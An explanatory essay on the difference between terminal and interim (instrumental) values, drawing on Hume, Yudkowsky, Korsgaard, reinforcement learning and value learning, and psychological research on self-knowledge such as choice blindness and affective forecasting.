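# Terminal and Interim Values: The Problem of Learning What a Person Ultimately Wants

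## What is the difference between a terminal value and an interim value?

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An interim value is something a person wants as a step towards something else, and would drop if it stopped leading there. Someone who takes a bus across town to see a friend wants the ride only as a way to get there, and would no longer want it if the friend moved in next door. Philosophers have made this distinction since ancient Greece, mostly using the terms "ends" and "means", or "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value. It is now also a practical problem for artificial intelligence researchers who want a machine to learn what a person wants and then help bring it about. Most of the things such a machine can observe people doing and choosing are things they want only because of what they lead to.

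### Hume's chain of questions

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a classic illustration in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man who is asked why he exercises answers that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he answers that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume calls avoiding pain an "ultimate end" because the man does not want it for the sake of anything else.

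The same man might instead have said that he wants health because he needs it for his work, that he works for money, and that money buys him pleasure, which he wants for no further reason. So one want can belong to two chains of reasons, and following one of them to its end may explain only part of why the man exercises.

Hume says the questions must run out because the chain cannot go on for ever. The thought behind this appears earlier in the appendix, where he writes that usefulness is only a tendency towards some end, and that if we did not care about the end we would not care about the means either. A means gets its appeal from what it leads to, so if everything were only a means, the appeal would have no source. The same reasoning seems to count against a chain that loops back on itself (health for work, work for money, money for doctors, doctors for health), though Hume does not discuss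 that case.

Philosophers make a similar argument about what is good, as distinct from what anyone wants. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, and their being pleased "just is" good. John Dewey objected that an end in one setting is a means in another, so a timeless list of ends is a mistake. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that all value is derivative, partly because nobody could know that a thing had intrinsic value. The encyclopedia replies that something may have intrinsic value even if we can't know that it does. That is logically fair, but it is little help to anyone trying to find out what a person's ends are. Dewey's point weakens Hume's argument less than it might appear to, since a chain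 of reasons can stop somewhere on each occasion without always stopping at the same place.

Hume's argument gives a reason to think that a chain of wants has an end, but it does not show that two people's chains end in the same want, or that the man in the example has described his own chain correctly.

### A version with numbers

English does little to distinguish the two kinds of value. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb. He shows that his first attempt at a definition fails, which is that people want instrumental things because of their expected consequences and terminal things whatever their consequences. If saving his sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would grieve, but he would withhold the penicillin.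 The definition therefore implies that her life was never a terminal value, because his wish to save it depended on what would happen next. This must be wrong, because he did not want her alive *as a means* to the Earth's survival.

To get round this, Yudkowsky sets out a simple model of a decision-maker. It has four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a number for each outcome that records how much the person wants it (its utility), and, for each action, the probability of each outcome. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of utility times probability:

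EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O given A)

In his example the outcomes are that the sister lives, with utility 1, or dies, with utility 0. With penicillin her chance of living is 0.9, and without it 0.3. The sums are then short:

- Give penicillin: (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9
- Withhold it: (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = 0.3

The brother gives the penicillin. It is worth 0.6 to him, the difference between the two figures, entirely because of what he thinks it will do. Suppose he then comes to believe that she has a severe allergy, and that penicillin would cut her chance of living to 0.1. Giving it now scores 0.1 against 0.3 for withholding it, so he fights to keep the syringe away from her. He wants her alive exactly as much as before, but the interim value of penicillin has changed because his belief about its effect has changed.

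The model also resolves the black hole problem. An outcome in the model is a whole course of events, so "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with a single score. If her survival scores 1 and the loss of the Earth scores minus one million, the total is very low, but her survival still adds 1 to it. A terminal value is a term in that total, so it counts directly, though other terms can outweigh it. "Terminal" therefore doesn't mean "overriding" or "unconditional", as people sometimes assume.

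The simplest version of the model has no interim values, because actions lead directly to outcomes. They appear once the model includes intermediate events. If state B reliably leads to C, however B is reached, a planner who wants C can aim for B and do much less calculation. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as this kind of shortcut, to be dropped where it stops working. A person who wants chocolate wants to drive to the supermarket, and so wants to get into the car, but would not get in by tearing the door off with a steam shovel.

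Yudkowsky uses the same model against an old argument for universal selfishness. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. If she dies pushing him out of the path of a truck, the philosopher says she must have valued that choice more than the others because it gave her a feeling of importance. Yudkowsky objects that this answer switches from the outcomes she wanted to the expected utility she assigned to an action. In the model, every chosen action has the highest expected utility, whether or not the chooser is selfish, so her choice alone cannot show what she wanted. Both of Hume's chains end in pleasure or pain, but a terminal value can just as well be an outcome such as her son being alive.

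### Wanting the same thing both ways

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983) that being wanted for its own sake is different from being valuable in itself. People value some things as ends and others as means, which she calls final and instrumental goods. She uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for a separate distinction, between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from an outside source. On her account, the opposite of "instrumental" is "final", and pairing it with "intrinsic" confuses how people value a thing with where its value comes from.

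Terminal values are what Korsgaard calls final goods, considered from the point of view of the person who wants them. Calling something a person's terminal value describes the person and leaves open whether the thing is worth valuing. Rae Langton (2007) illustrates this distinction with two examples in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. A miser values money for its own sake, although money is useful as a means to other things. A child may love a tattered teddy bear for its own sake even if the bear has no value.

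In Korsgaard's best-known example, a person wants a mink coat as a means and also, partly, as an end. A coat is for keeping out the cold, and nobody would have thought of one without cold weather. But people who want mink coats will not swap them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas are warmer, and someone might list a mink coat among the things they have always wanted, next to travel or peace of mind.

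Miles Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that the coat can have final value. He argues that any final value it had would depend partly on its usefulness, and that the coat is useful only because something else, such as warmth, is good. Its value would therefore derive from the value of something else, which the usual accounts of final value rule out. He suggests that such objects have sentimental value instead. His argument against final value is a serious objection to Korsgaard's claim about what is *good* as an end. It has less force against the claim about what people *want*, because a person can want a coat for its own sake whether or not the coat merits it, as the miser wants money.

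One test of whether a want is interim is whether the person would drop it if the thing stopped being useful. Dropping it is good evidence that the want was interim, but not proof. Korsgaard allows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that people may value luxurious instruments for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. For example, the owner of an enamelled frying pan might lose all interest in it once it could no longer fry an egg, even if they had wanted it for more than frying while it worked.

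Langton adds two corrections. First, valuing something "for the sake of something else" doesn't always mean valuing it as a means. Her character Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, without expecting the ring to produce anything. Second, a thing can be useful before anyone values it, as penicillin was for thousands of years before its discovery. What actually leads to a person's ends can differ from what the person believes will lead to them, and the person's wants follow the belief.

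### Why "interim"

Most writers call interim values "instrumental", and the two words refer to the same wants. "Interim" emphasizes that these wants are temporary. A person holds one until they reach the goal it serves, find a better way to reach that goal, or learn that it never served the goal at all. Terminal values may change too. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* describes human terminal values as changeable and often in conflict with one another. But learning about consequences gives a person no reason to give up a terminal value, only a reason to pursue it differently or to let something else outweigh it in a particular case.

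The word "interim" is also useful for wants that seem terminal until someone asks what they serve. In the wiki entry's example, a student studies only to qualify for a profession, so good grades are a means and the job is the end. But the job presumably serves something further, such as a steady income or a parent's good opinion, so it is terminal only in relation to the grades. A description of someone's goals can stop at the job because the person stopped there, or because nobody asked why they wanted it.

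### Rewards, values and learning what someone wants

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, has its own terms for this contrast. Sutton and Barto explain them in the *Introduction* to their standard textbook. A reward function scores each situation by how good it is in itself. A value function scores a situation by its own reward plus the reward expected to follow. A situation can therefore have a low reward but a high value if good things regularly come after it.

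Suppose Hume's man is choosing between running and staying in bed on a weekday morning. He dislikes running and likes staying in bed. Good health afterwards is worth 5 to him, poor health is worth 0, and there are no further consequences.

| Morning | Reward | Chance of good health afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | −1 | 0.8 | −1 + (0.8 × 5) = 3 |
| Staying in bed | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + (0.2 × 5) = 2 |

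Staying in bed has the higher reward, but running has the higher value, so a sensible man runs. If he then learns that running does no more for his health than lying in bed, the value of running falls to −1 + (0.2 × 5) = 0, and he stays in bed. As with the penicillin, only the expected consequences have changed, not the rewards.

Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be no values to estimate. This is similar to Hume's remark about indifference. They also point out that decisions are based on values. Someone who watches the man lace up his shoes therefore sees the effect of the last column of the table and has to infer the second.

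*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) applies these terms to human goals. The reward function expresses what a person wants for its own sake, and value includes what the person wants for the sake of later reward. "Reward" here need not mean pleasure, since a reward function can assign reward to a sister's survival.

Value learning means having a machine infer what a person wants from evidence, instead of giving it a written objective. The evidence may be what the person does, what they choose when offered options, or what they say. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant could help by finding her a healthier ice cream.

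Inverse reinforcement learning infers values from behaviour by looking for a reward function that would account for what someone does. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. In the penicillin example, the observer sees what the brother does with the syringe and works out how much he wants each outcome. This requires an assumption about the brother's planner, which is the whole process, biases included, by which he turns wants into acts. The simplest assumption is that he knows the odds and picks the best action available.

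In learning from pairwise choices, a person looks at two short sequences of events, such as two clips of a robot at work, and picks the better one. In the common method that Marklund and colleagues describe, the learner adds up the reward in each sequence and subtracts the lower total from the higher to get d. It assumes that the person picks the sequence with the higher total with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d). Equal totals give even odds, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives about 95 per cent. The learner then adjusts its estimate of the rewards until the predicted odds fit the person's picks as closely as possible. This method assumes that people judge a sequence only by what happens inside it. If they also consider where it leads, the learner can count interim value as reward, an error that Marklund and colleagues call conflation.

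### Two kinds of mistake

A person, or a machine trying to help, can be wrong about the person's ends or about the means to them. People may not know their own ends, and Yudkowsky thinks they generally do not. They may also pursue things that do not lead where they expect.

The two problems have different remedies. The brother with false beliefs about penicillin may be clear about what he wants, and a doctor can quickly correct those beliefs. Hume's man may know everything about exercise and still be unable to tell whether he wants his health to avoid pain or to go on earning. On an ordinary day this makes no difference, because he would go for the same run either way. It would begin to matter if he inherited a fortune, because he would no longer need his health to earn a living but would still need it to avoid pain.

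An observer may find it hard to tell the two mistakes apart. Suppose the man keeps running after it has stopped doing him any good. He may not know this, or he may have come to like running, in which case he isn't making a mistake.

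## How well do people know what they ultimately want?

The man who keeps running after it has stopped doing him any good could presumably settle the question by saying whether he has come to like it, but only if he knows. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky writes that people can find out what their values are, and where they came from, only through error-prone "projects of cognitive archaeology". He offers no experiments in support, and it isn't obvious at first what kind of ignorance he means.

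### What people are supposed not to know

Yudkowsky thinks people handle means and ends well enough in practice but get confused when they try to describe them. He rarely sees anyone lose track of a plan they made themselves, and people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate once they know it is gone.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that the two kinds of want feel alike. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" are both moral convictions, and they don't feel as different as sight and sound do. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that they want less crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. An opponent who defends guns for the sake of freedom may value freedom in itself or for what it brings. Yudkowsky suspects that people don't store the history of how they came to value things. They can instead test their wants with dilemmas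 of the form "would you do X if Y?" and see which ones they still hold. He thinks this often works, though a misleading dilemma or a gap in the argument can make it fail.

A person may therefore know that they want something without knowing whether they want it for its own sake. This kind of ignorance matters most for Yudkowsky's claim. Most of the well-known work on self-knowledge is about other questions, such as whether people know that they want a thing, why they chose it, or how it will make them feel, so applying it to his claim requires further argument.

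### Looking at the tea

People who want a cup of tea usually know they want it, but would find it hard to explain how they know. One answer is that they know by thinking about the tea. Byrne's *Knowing What I Want* builds on the philosopher Gareth Evans's suggestion that people find out what they believe by looking at the world. For example, someone who wonders whether they believe it is raining considers the weather, not their own mind.

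Byrne extends this to desire. In his example, a friend asks whether he would like to go to a sushi bar across town or an Indian restaurant across the street. He compares the food, the décor and the bother of getting there, which are mostly facts about the options rather than about his own psychology. He decides on the Indian restaurant and answers that he wants to go there.

His first attempt at a rule is that if doing something is the best option, you should believe that you want to do it. This fails in both directions. He may want sushi too, even though it comes second. And if the friend is a bore who would be terribly offended by a refusal, dinner may be the best option although he doesn't want it at all. Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", in the sense of pleasant or choice:

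*If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.*

The rule can still give the wrong answer. Byrne imagines lying miserably on the sofa, knowing that a bike ride would cheer him up but not wanting to go. He thinks such cases are unusual, because people tend to want what they find desirable. Even then, he need not be mistaken about what he wants. The bicycle is right there and he sees nothing good about staying on the sofa, so he can infer from staying put that he does not want to go.

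Other philosophers have developed Evans's idea in different ways, but *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that Evans may not have thought it worked for anything except belief. In *What Do You Really Want?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Quassim Cassam argues against the related view that people learn what they want by asking what they ought rationally to want. Someone whose doctor has told them to drink less has a good reason not to want a gin and tonic, but can want one anyway. This objection is weaker against Byrne's view, because the drink can still look delicious, which is enough to make it desirable in his sense.

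Byrne's rule poses a difficulty for terminal values because it merges the two kinds of reason. Good food and a short journey both make the Indian restaurant desirable, though the short journey matters mainly because it saves trouble. Someone following the rule combines both reasons into the single conclusion "I want to go there".

One could add a similar second rule: if something would be desirable even if nothing further came of it, believe that you want it for its own sake. Byrne does not propose this rule, and it would be much harder to apply. Hume's man would have to imagine a world where illness did not hurt and work did not require health, and then judge whether being healthy still appealed to him, as in one of Yudkowsky's dilemmas. Byrne says that a man who claims to want tea has authority because he then drinks the tea and is visibly satisfied, but nothing Hume's man does next will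 test his judgment about an imaginary world. Even among ordinary desires, Byrne allows that people might reasonably doubt a man's claim that he wants to run the company or stay single forever.

### Katherine's second child

Some wants take time to discover. Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009) describes a woman called Katherine who is watching her son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She doesn't know whether she wants another child. She lingers over the memory of holding a newborn while putting away clothes her son has outgrown. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that could be envy. She tries telling herself that she wants another child, but it doesn't feel quite right. Then she notices that the child in her daydreams is always just like her son, and she decides that she wants "this one all over again".

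Lawlor treats learning what one wants as an inference about causes. Katherine asks what makes her keep thinking about babies and looks for the desire that best explains it. The right desire should explain her daydreams, and the daydreams should change once she accepts that she has it. Her pangs may stop, and she may start to wonder how to have a child instead of whether to. Lawlor says that neither sign is proof. Some people find it so uncomfortable not to know what they want that they hold on to the first tolerable answer.

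On a rival account, which Lawlor attributes to Richard Moran, Katherine asks whether another child is *to be* desired and forms the desire by making up her mind, rather than by discovering a fact about herself that she had overlooked. Lawlor replies that this misdescribes the search, because Katherine may feel that she really does or doesn't want a child and is failing to find out which. The feeling is only weak evidence, since someone who had not yet made up her mind might feel the same way. But people sometimes discover from a pang of disappointment that they had been hoping for something, and that is hard to describe as a decision.

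Cassam thinks all knowledge of one's desires works like Katherine's, only faster. A person asked what they would like to drink pictures a gin and tonic, or remembers enjoying one last night, and infers what they want from their reaction. The inference can be wrong. His draft book chapter *Self-Knowledge and Inference* describes a diner who orders champagne and realizes while saying the words that they want a vodka martini. Cassam admits that the diner may have changed their mind, but they may also have learned what they wanted all along.

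Philosophers have mostly studied easier cases, such as how people know that they believe they are wearing socks, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Cassam's *Self-Knowledge for Humans*. Cassam thinks knowing one's values is harder because it takes more effort, meets more obstacles and is tied to a person's self-image. In a draft chapter, *Knowing Yourself*, he cites the Labour politician Tony Benn, who asked in an early diary, "Am I a socialist?" To answer, Benn would have had to look for a pattern in what he wanted and how he explained events. Looking at how he lived would not have been enough, since Friedrich Engels lived very well and drank heavily, yet it would be hard to argue that he was not a socialist. *Distinctive substantial self-knowledge and the possibility of self-improvement* (2023) disputes part of this, arguing that self-knowledge on weighty matters is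 often different in kind from ordinary knowledge based on evidence.

Cassam's most useful example for separating ends from means comes from Proust. Marcel has concluded, after careful self-analysis, that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he hears that she has left, and his anguish convinces him that he does. Cassam accepts that Marcel may be right but points out that he could also feel anguish at losing someone he merely depended on. If Marcel loves her, he presumably wants her for her own sake, whereas if he only depends on her, he wants her for what she provides. He would be right in either case that he wants her back, but he can't tell from the anguish alone which of these is the reason.

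The same is true of Katherine. She may want her son's infancy again for itself, or for a closeness that she could find with him at ten. With Lawlor's method, she can learn that she wants something and correct her idea of what it is. To find out whether the want is terminal, she would have to imagine getting the closeness some other way and see what happens to the longing.

Sometimes, however, people know their ends better than their means. *How do we know our own desires?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that people can be wrong about which of two cookies they want because they don't know which is more delicious, but others trust them when they say they want something delicious. It is harder to identify the end behind a want like Katherine's or Benn's, which has built up over years and could serve several purposes at once.

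### Whether the reactions themselves are clear

If people learn what they want from their feelings, they need to be right about those feelings. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that they often are not, even when they are calm and paying attention. He asks whether joy always feels the same and whether it is in the head or the chest. He finds that most people hesitate, though these questions are in principle no harder than how many wheels a car has. In another example, his wife tells him he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely checks his feelings and finds no anger, but later accepts that she was right.

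Schwitzgebel suspects that people have a poor sense of what brings them pleasure and suffering, such as whether they really enjoy Christmas, or whether they are happier weeding the garden or taking the family to a restaurant. This is awkward for Hume, who holds that repeatedly asking why a person wants something ends in pleasure or pain. In *Self-Ignorance*, Schwitzgebel (2010) extends his doubts to people's most morally important attitudes. He also names Hume among the philosophers who thought highly of self-knowledge, since Hume held that people can be certain of their own sensations.

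Much of this argument relies on readers looking inward and sharing Schwitzgebel's uncertainty. His evidence about vision is firmer. People think they see a wide area sharply, but someone who stares straight ahead and slowly brings a playing card in from the side cannot read it until it is almost at the centre. However, a mistake about eyesight need not carry over to what a person cares about. Someone who cannot say where in their body they feel grief may have no doubt that they wanted their sister to live. Schwitzgebel's argument casts more doubt on finer judgments, such as whether Katherine's pang was envy, and Lawlor's method depends on those judgments.

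### Four identical pairs of stockings

Psychologists have tested a different kind of self-knowledge, namely whether people can say why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described posing as consumer researchers in a shop and asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left, 17 per cent the next, 31 per cent the third and 40 per cent the one on the far right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have affected their choice.

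Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own choices, they often do not observe the cause. They give whatever reason seems plausible, much as an outsider would. In several of the studies they described, outsiders who had only heard about the situation gave the same explanations as the participants.

The evidence has drawn two important criticisms. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that many of the effects appeared only in comparisons between groups, so no participant could have noticed them. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggested another explanation for the stocking result. Shoppers may have looked along the row from left to right and switched to each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the one they favored so far. Position would then have affected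 their choice only through their comparisons of quality, and "I chose it for the quality" would be close to the truth.

Even on the original interpretation, the shoppers knew that they wanted good stockings. Position affected their choice, but nobody valued a pair for being on the right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

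Their result does bear on Hume's method, though, because the method is to ask a man why he wants things. He may say he exercises for his health because he remembers deciding to exercise for that reason, or because health is the reason people usually give. In the second case, he answers each further "why?" with another plausible reason until he runs out of them, and the resulting chain may or may not match his actual reasons.

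### Defending the choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, found that people sometimes gave reasons for a choice that could not have been the real ones. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the switches immediately. The figure rose to about 26 per cent when it included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Some people justified the choice by citing a feature, such as earrings, that their original choice did not have. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

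Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, ran a tasting stall in a supermarket and secretly swapped the jams or teas after shoppers had chosen. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

A preference between two jams or two strangers' faces may be slight, and a person could forget it within seconds without being ignorant of anything important. Moral principles ought to be a better test. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some participants rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible, and others rated statements about current issues. A concealed slip of paper then reversed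 the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

This evidence is stronger but harder to interpret. Participants had good reason to trust a form they had just filled in. They may also have had no settled view about an abstract sentence, and so no terminal value to forget. The experiment does show that a fluent defence of a principle is poor evidence that the speaker holds it.

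Defending a choice they didn't make can also change people's preferences. Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, found that people who had accepted the wrong photograph as their choice were more likely to choose that face later. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that political attitudes were still altered a week after a similar trick. So people may change their values by trying to work out what they are. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell assume that values are more stable, in a model where people learn about their values by using feelings of reward as evidence.

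### Getting tenure and other disappointments

People also misjudge how they will feel when they get what they want. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert, Elizabeth Pinel, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure, which gives an academic a permanent post. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. Yet among former assistant professors who had already received their decisions, those who got tenure were not reliably happier than those who were refused it. Gilbert and Wilson argued that people overlook how well they adapt to bad news. They later called the tendency to overestimate the emotional effect of events the "impact bias". An obvious weakness of the tenure comparison is that the people who made the forecasts were not the people whose later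 happiness the researchers measured.

Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues made a more general objection in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). Many studies asked people how happy they would be after an event, which participants took to mean how they would feel *about* it. After the event, researchers asked how happy they were in general, without mentioning the event. When Levine and colleagues asked matching questions about an election and an exam grade, people accurately predicted how intensely they would feel about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013), disputing the group's analysis of earlier research and citing studies without this flaw in which people still overestimated their feelings.

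Later work suggests that the two sides were partly measuring different things. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) followed 643 students waiting for an exam grade and 706 Americans around the 2016 presidential election. Participants were better at predicting how strongly they would feel about the outcome than how often they would feel that way or what their overall mood would be. For example, a voter may correctly predict that losing will hurt but misjudge how much it will affect their mood over the following month.

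None of this shows that the assistant professors misunderstood their ends. If they wanted tenure only in order to be happy, they were wrong about a *means*. If they wanted it for its own sake, how happy they expected it to make them is irrelevant, just as Yudkowsky's mother does not want her son alive to improve her own mood. To conclude from the research that people want the wrong thing, we must also assume that good feelings are what they ultimately want.

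Its effect on self-knowledge is less direct. Both Yudkowsky's dilemmas and Katherine's daydreams require a person to imagine a situation and notice how they react to it. If people picture the moment of success but leave out the ordinary weeks that follow, they are reacting to only part of the situation. A young academic who imagines life without tenure may conclude that nothing else matters to her, when she has mostly imagined the afternoon the letter arrives.

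### Wanting without liking

Wanting something and enjoying it can occur separately, even when no one makes a false prediction. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studies how rats and mice respond to sweet tastes, partly by watching their faces, because a rat licks its lips at sugar and gapes at something bitter. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost up to about 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats would not eat, even with food in front of them, but they licked their lips normally when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths.

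In *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards*, Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. These mice went after a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice did, but their faces showed no more pleasure when they tasted it.

Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, which can differ from what a person wishes for on reflection. He and Robinson use the distinction to explain addiction, in which drugs can come to exert a stronger pull as they give less pleasure. Rodents' facial expressions are only distant evidence about human values, but the theory fits the familiar complaint of craving things one doesn't enjoy. It suggests that a person might mean at least three things by "what I want": what draws them, what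 they enjoy, and what they would choose on reflection. Yudkowsky makes the related point that the pleasure of looking forward to chocolate differs from the pleasure of eating it.

A smoker who reaches for a cigarette and says he wishes he didn't want it may know his values and be describing all three correctly. He would be mistaken to judge how much smoking matters to him by the strength of his craving. Lawlor's method could lead him to do that, because it starts from whatever keeps coming to mind. Lawlor speculates that desires produce vivid images because images that hold a person's attention make the person more likely to act on the desire. If so, Katherine's daydreams are good evidence that a desire strongly influences her, but much weaker evidence that she would be glad to have acted on it.

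## How do people come to confuse means with ends?

A man can keep taking a useless tonic for at least three reasons. He may believe that it cures his colds. He may have started it years ago for an illness that has since cleared up, and never asked whether he still needed it. Or he may have come to enjoy the taste and the ritual of measuring it out, and would take it whatever its effect.

These are different kinds of confusion, if they are all confusions. The man who thinks the tonic cures colds has a false belief about what a means achieves. The man whose illness cleared up still uses the means after its purpose has gone. For the man who enjoys the ceremony, the means has become an end. If someone told all three that the tonic does nothing, the first would stop, provided he believed it. The second would stop too, but he would also stop if reminded why he started. The third would keep taking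 it because he enjoys the ceremony.

### The remedy that seems to work

There is nothing wrong with the believer's ends, but why does his belief in the tonic survive years of use? A cold usually clears up within a week or so, whatever one does. Suppose he takes the tonic on the third day, when he feels worst, and is better by the weekend. In Yudkowsky's model of a decision-maker, being well by the weekend is worth 1 to him, and he puts the chance of it at 0.9 with the tonic and 0.4 without. The tonic is therefore worth 0.5 to him. If the chance is really 0.9 either way, the tonic is worth nothing, but he won't learn this from experience. He always takes the tonic, so he sees only that his estimate of 0.9 is correct and never gets to test his estimate of 0.4.

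When someone acts on a false belief, onlookers can easily think the person has a strange end. Yudkowsky writes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people who share the same values but disagree about the facts often decide that their opponents must be sociopaths, for example that the other side in the gun debate wants people dead. It would be a milder version of the same error to see someone's empty tonic bottles and conclude that they love tonic, when they drink it only because they wrongly believe it works.

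False beliefs about means can also shape whole careers. In *Economic Consequences of Mispredicting Utility*, Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2004) argue that people overrate what income and status will do for them, and so give too little time to family, friends and hobbies. They support this with data on commuting and reported well-being. If someone takes a better-paid job an hour further away to be happier, and the money doesn't make up for the journey, they chose the salary because of a false belief about what it would do for them. As with the research on tenure, this applies only to people who wanted the money for the sake of happiness.

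### Purposes that get lost

Yudkowsky argues in *Lost Purposes* (2007) that organisations often lose track of their own plans, though he thinks individuals rarely do. One Soviet shoe factory beat its quota by making large numbers of tiny shoes, and another reported cut leather as shoes. Their superiors didn't look closely, because they also wanted to report beating their quotas.

He argues that people confuse means with ends because an organisation can only reward what someone can measure today, which is usually an early step towards the goal. Every further step loses some information about the purpose and some of the incentive to achieve it. His most detailed example is American schoolbooks. The committees that buy them include none of the children who have to read them. Each committee buys for one school year, compares books by how many subjects they cover, and does not coordinate with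 the committee for the year below. Publishers therefore cram in as many subjects as they can. Teachers get through less than a quarter of the book, and the next year's teacher starts again.

This is a plausible account of how a purpose disappears, but it doesn't require anyone to be confused. The factory manager wanted to meet his quota, and he did. Yudkowsky also describes a student who takes a class in twelfth-century knitting patterns because she needs it for her degree, the degree for a master's, and the master's for a well-paid job. If anyone has lost a purpose here, it is the university, since the student knows why she is taking the class and intends to forget the knitting as soon as the exam is over.

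A person can lose track of a purpose only if something separates the means from the reason for it. This can happen when he learns the means from somebody else. Yudkowsky suggests that a swordsman who did not work out the art for himself may not know why he should parry at one moment and spring at another, and so may not notice when the usual move will no longer help him cut the enemy. It can also happen when someone keeps using interim value as a shortcut without checking it. A person who has labeled the tonic "good for me" saves himself some thought each morning, but the label doesn't change when his illness clears up.

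Habit is a third cause. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill writes that people first do many things for a reason and then carry on out of habit, sometimes without noticing until afterwards and sometimes against their own considered preference. He adds that a person with a settled purpose often wants a thing only because they are set on doing it, when originally it was the other way round. The forgetful man may be acting from habit too, and might not miss the bottle for a week if his wife threw it away.

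### Working for points

In the best-known experiment on chasing a means at the expense of the end, reported in *Medium Maximization* (Hsee, Yu and colleagues, 2003), one group of students chose between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task and vanilla, which is generally the more popular flavour. A separate group earned points instead, 60 for the short task and 100 for the long one, and could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 for pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same, but more than half of this group chose the longer task and pistachio.

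Hsee and colleagues call points of this kind a medium, a token that is worthless in itself but can be traded for something people want. They think a medium can mislead people in several ways. It can make an option look better than it is, as when 100 points seem much more than 60. It can make an uncertain reward look certain, for example if a task earns a guaranteed 100 points but the points buy only a lottery ticket. It can also hide diminishing returns. If every hour of work earns ten points, the tenth hour looks as worthwhile as the first, even if the first fifty points buy a good dinner and the next fifty buy a coffee.

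The students' mistake looks more like the believer's, a false impression of what the longer task would bring. Some of them may have reasoned that ice cream costing 100 points must be better than ice cream costing 50, which is often a sensible inference from prices. They can hardly have forgotten their purpose, because the experimenters had told them what the points would buy. The points had not become an end for them either, since they traded them in.

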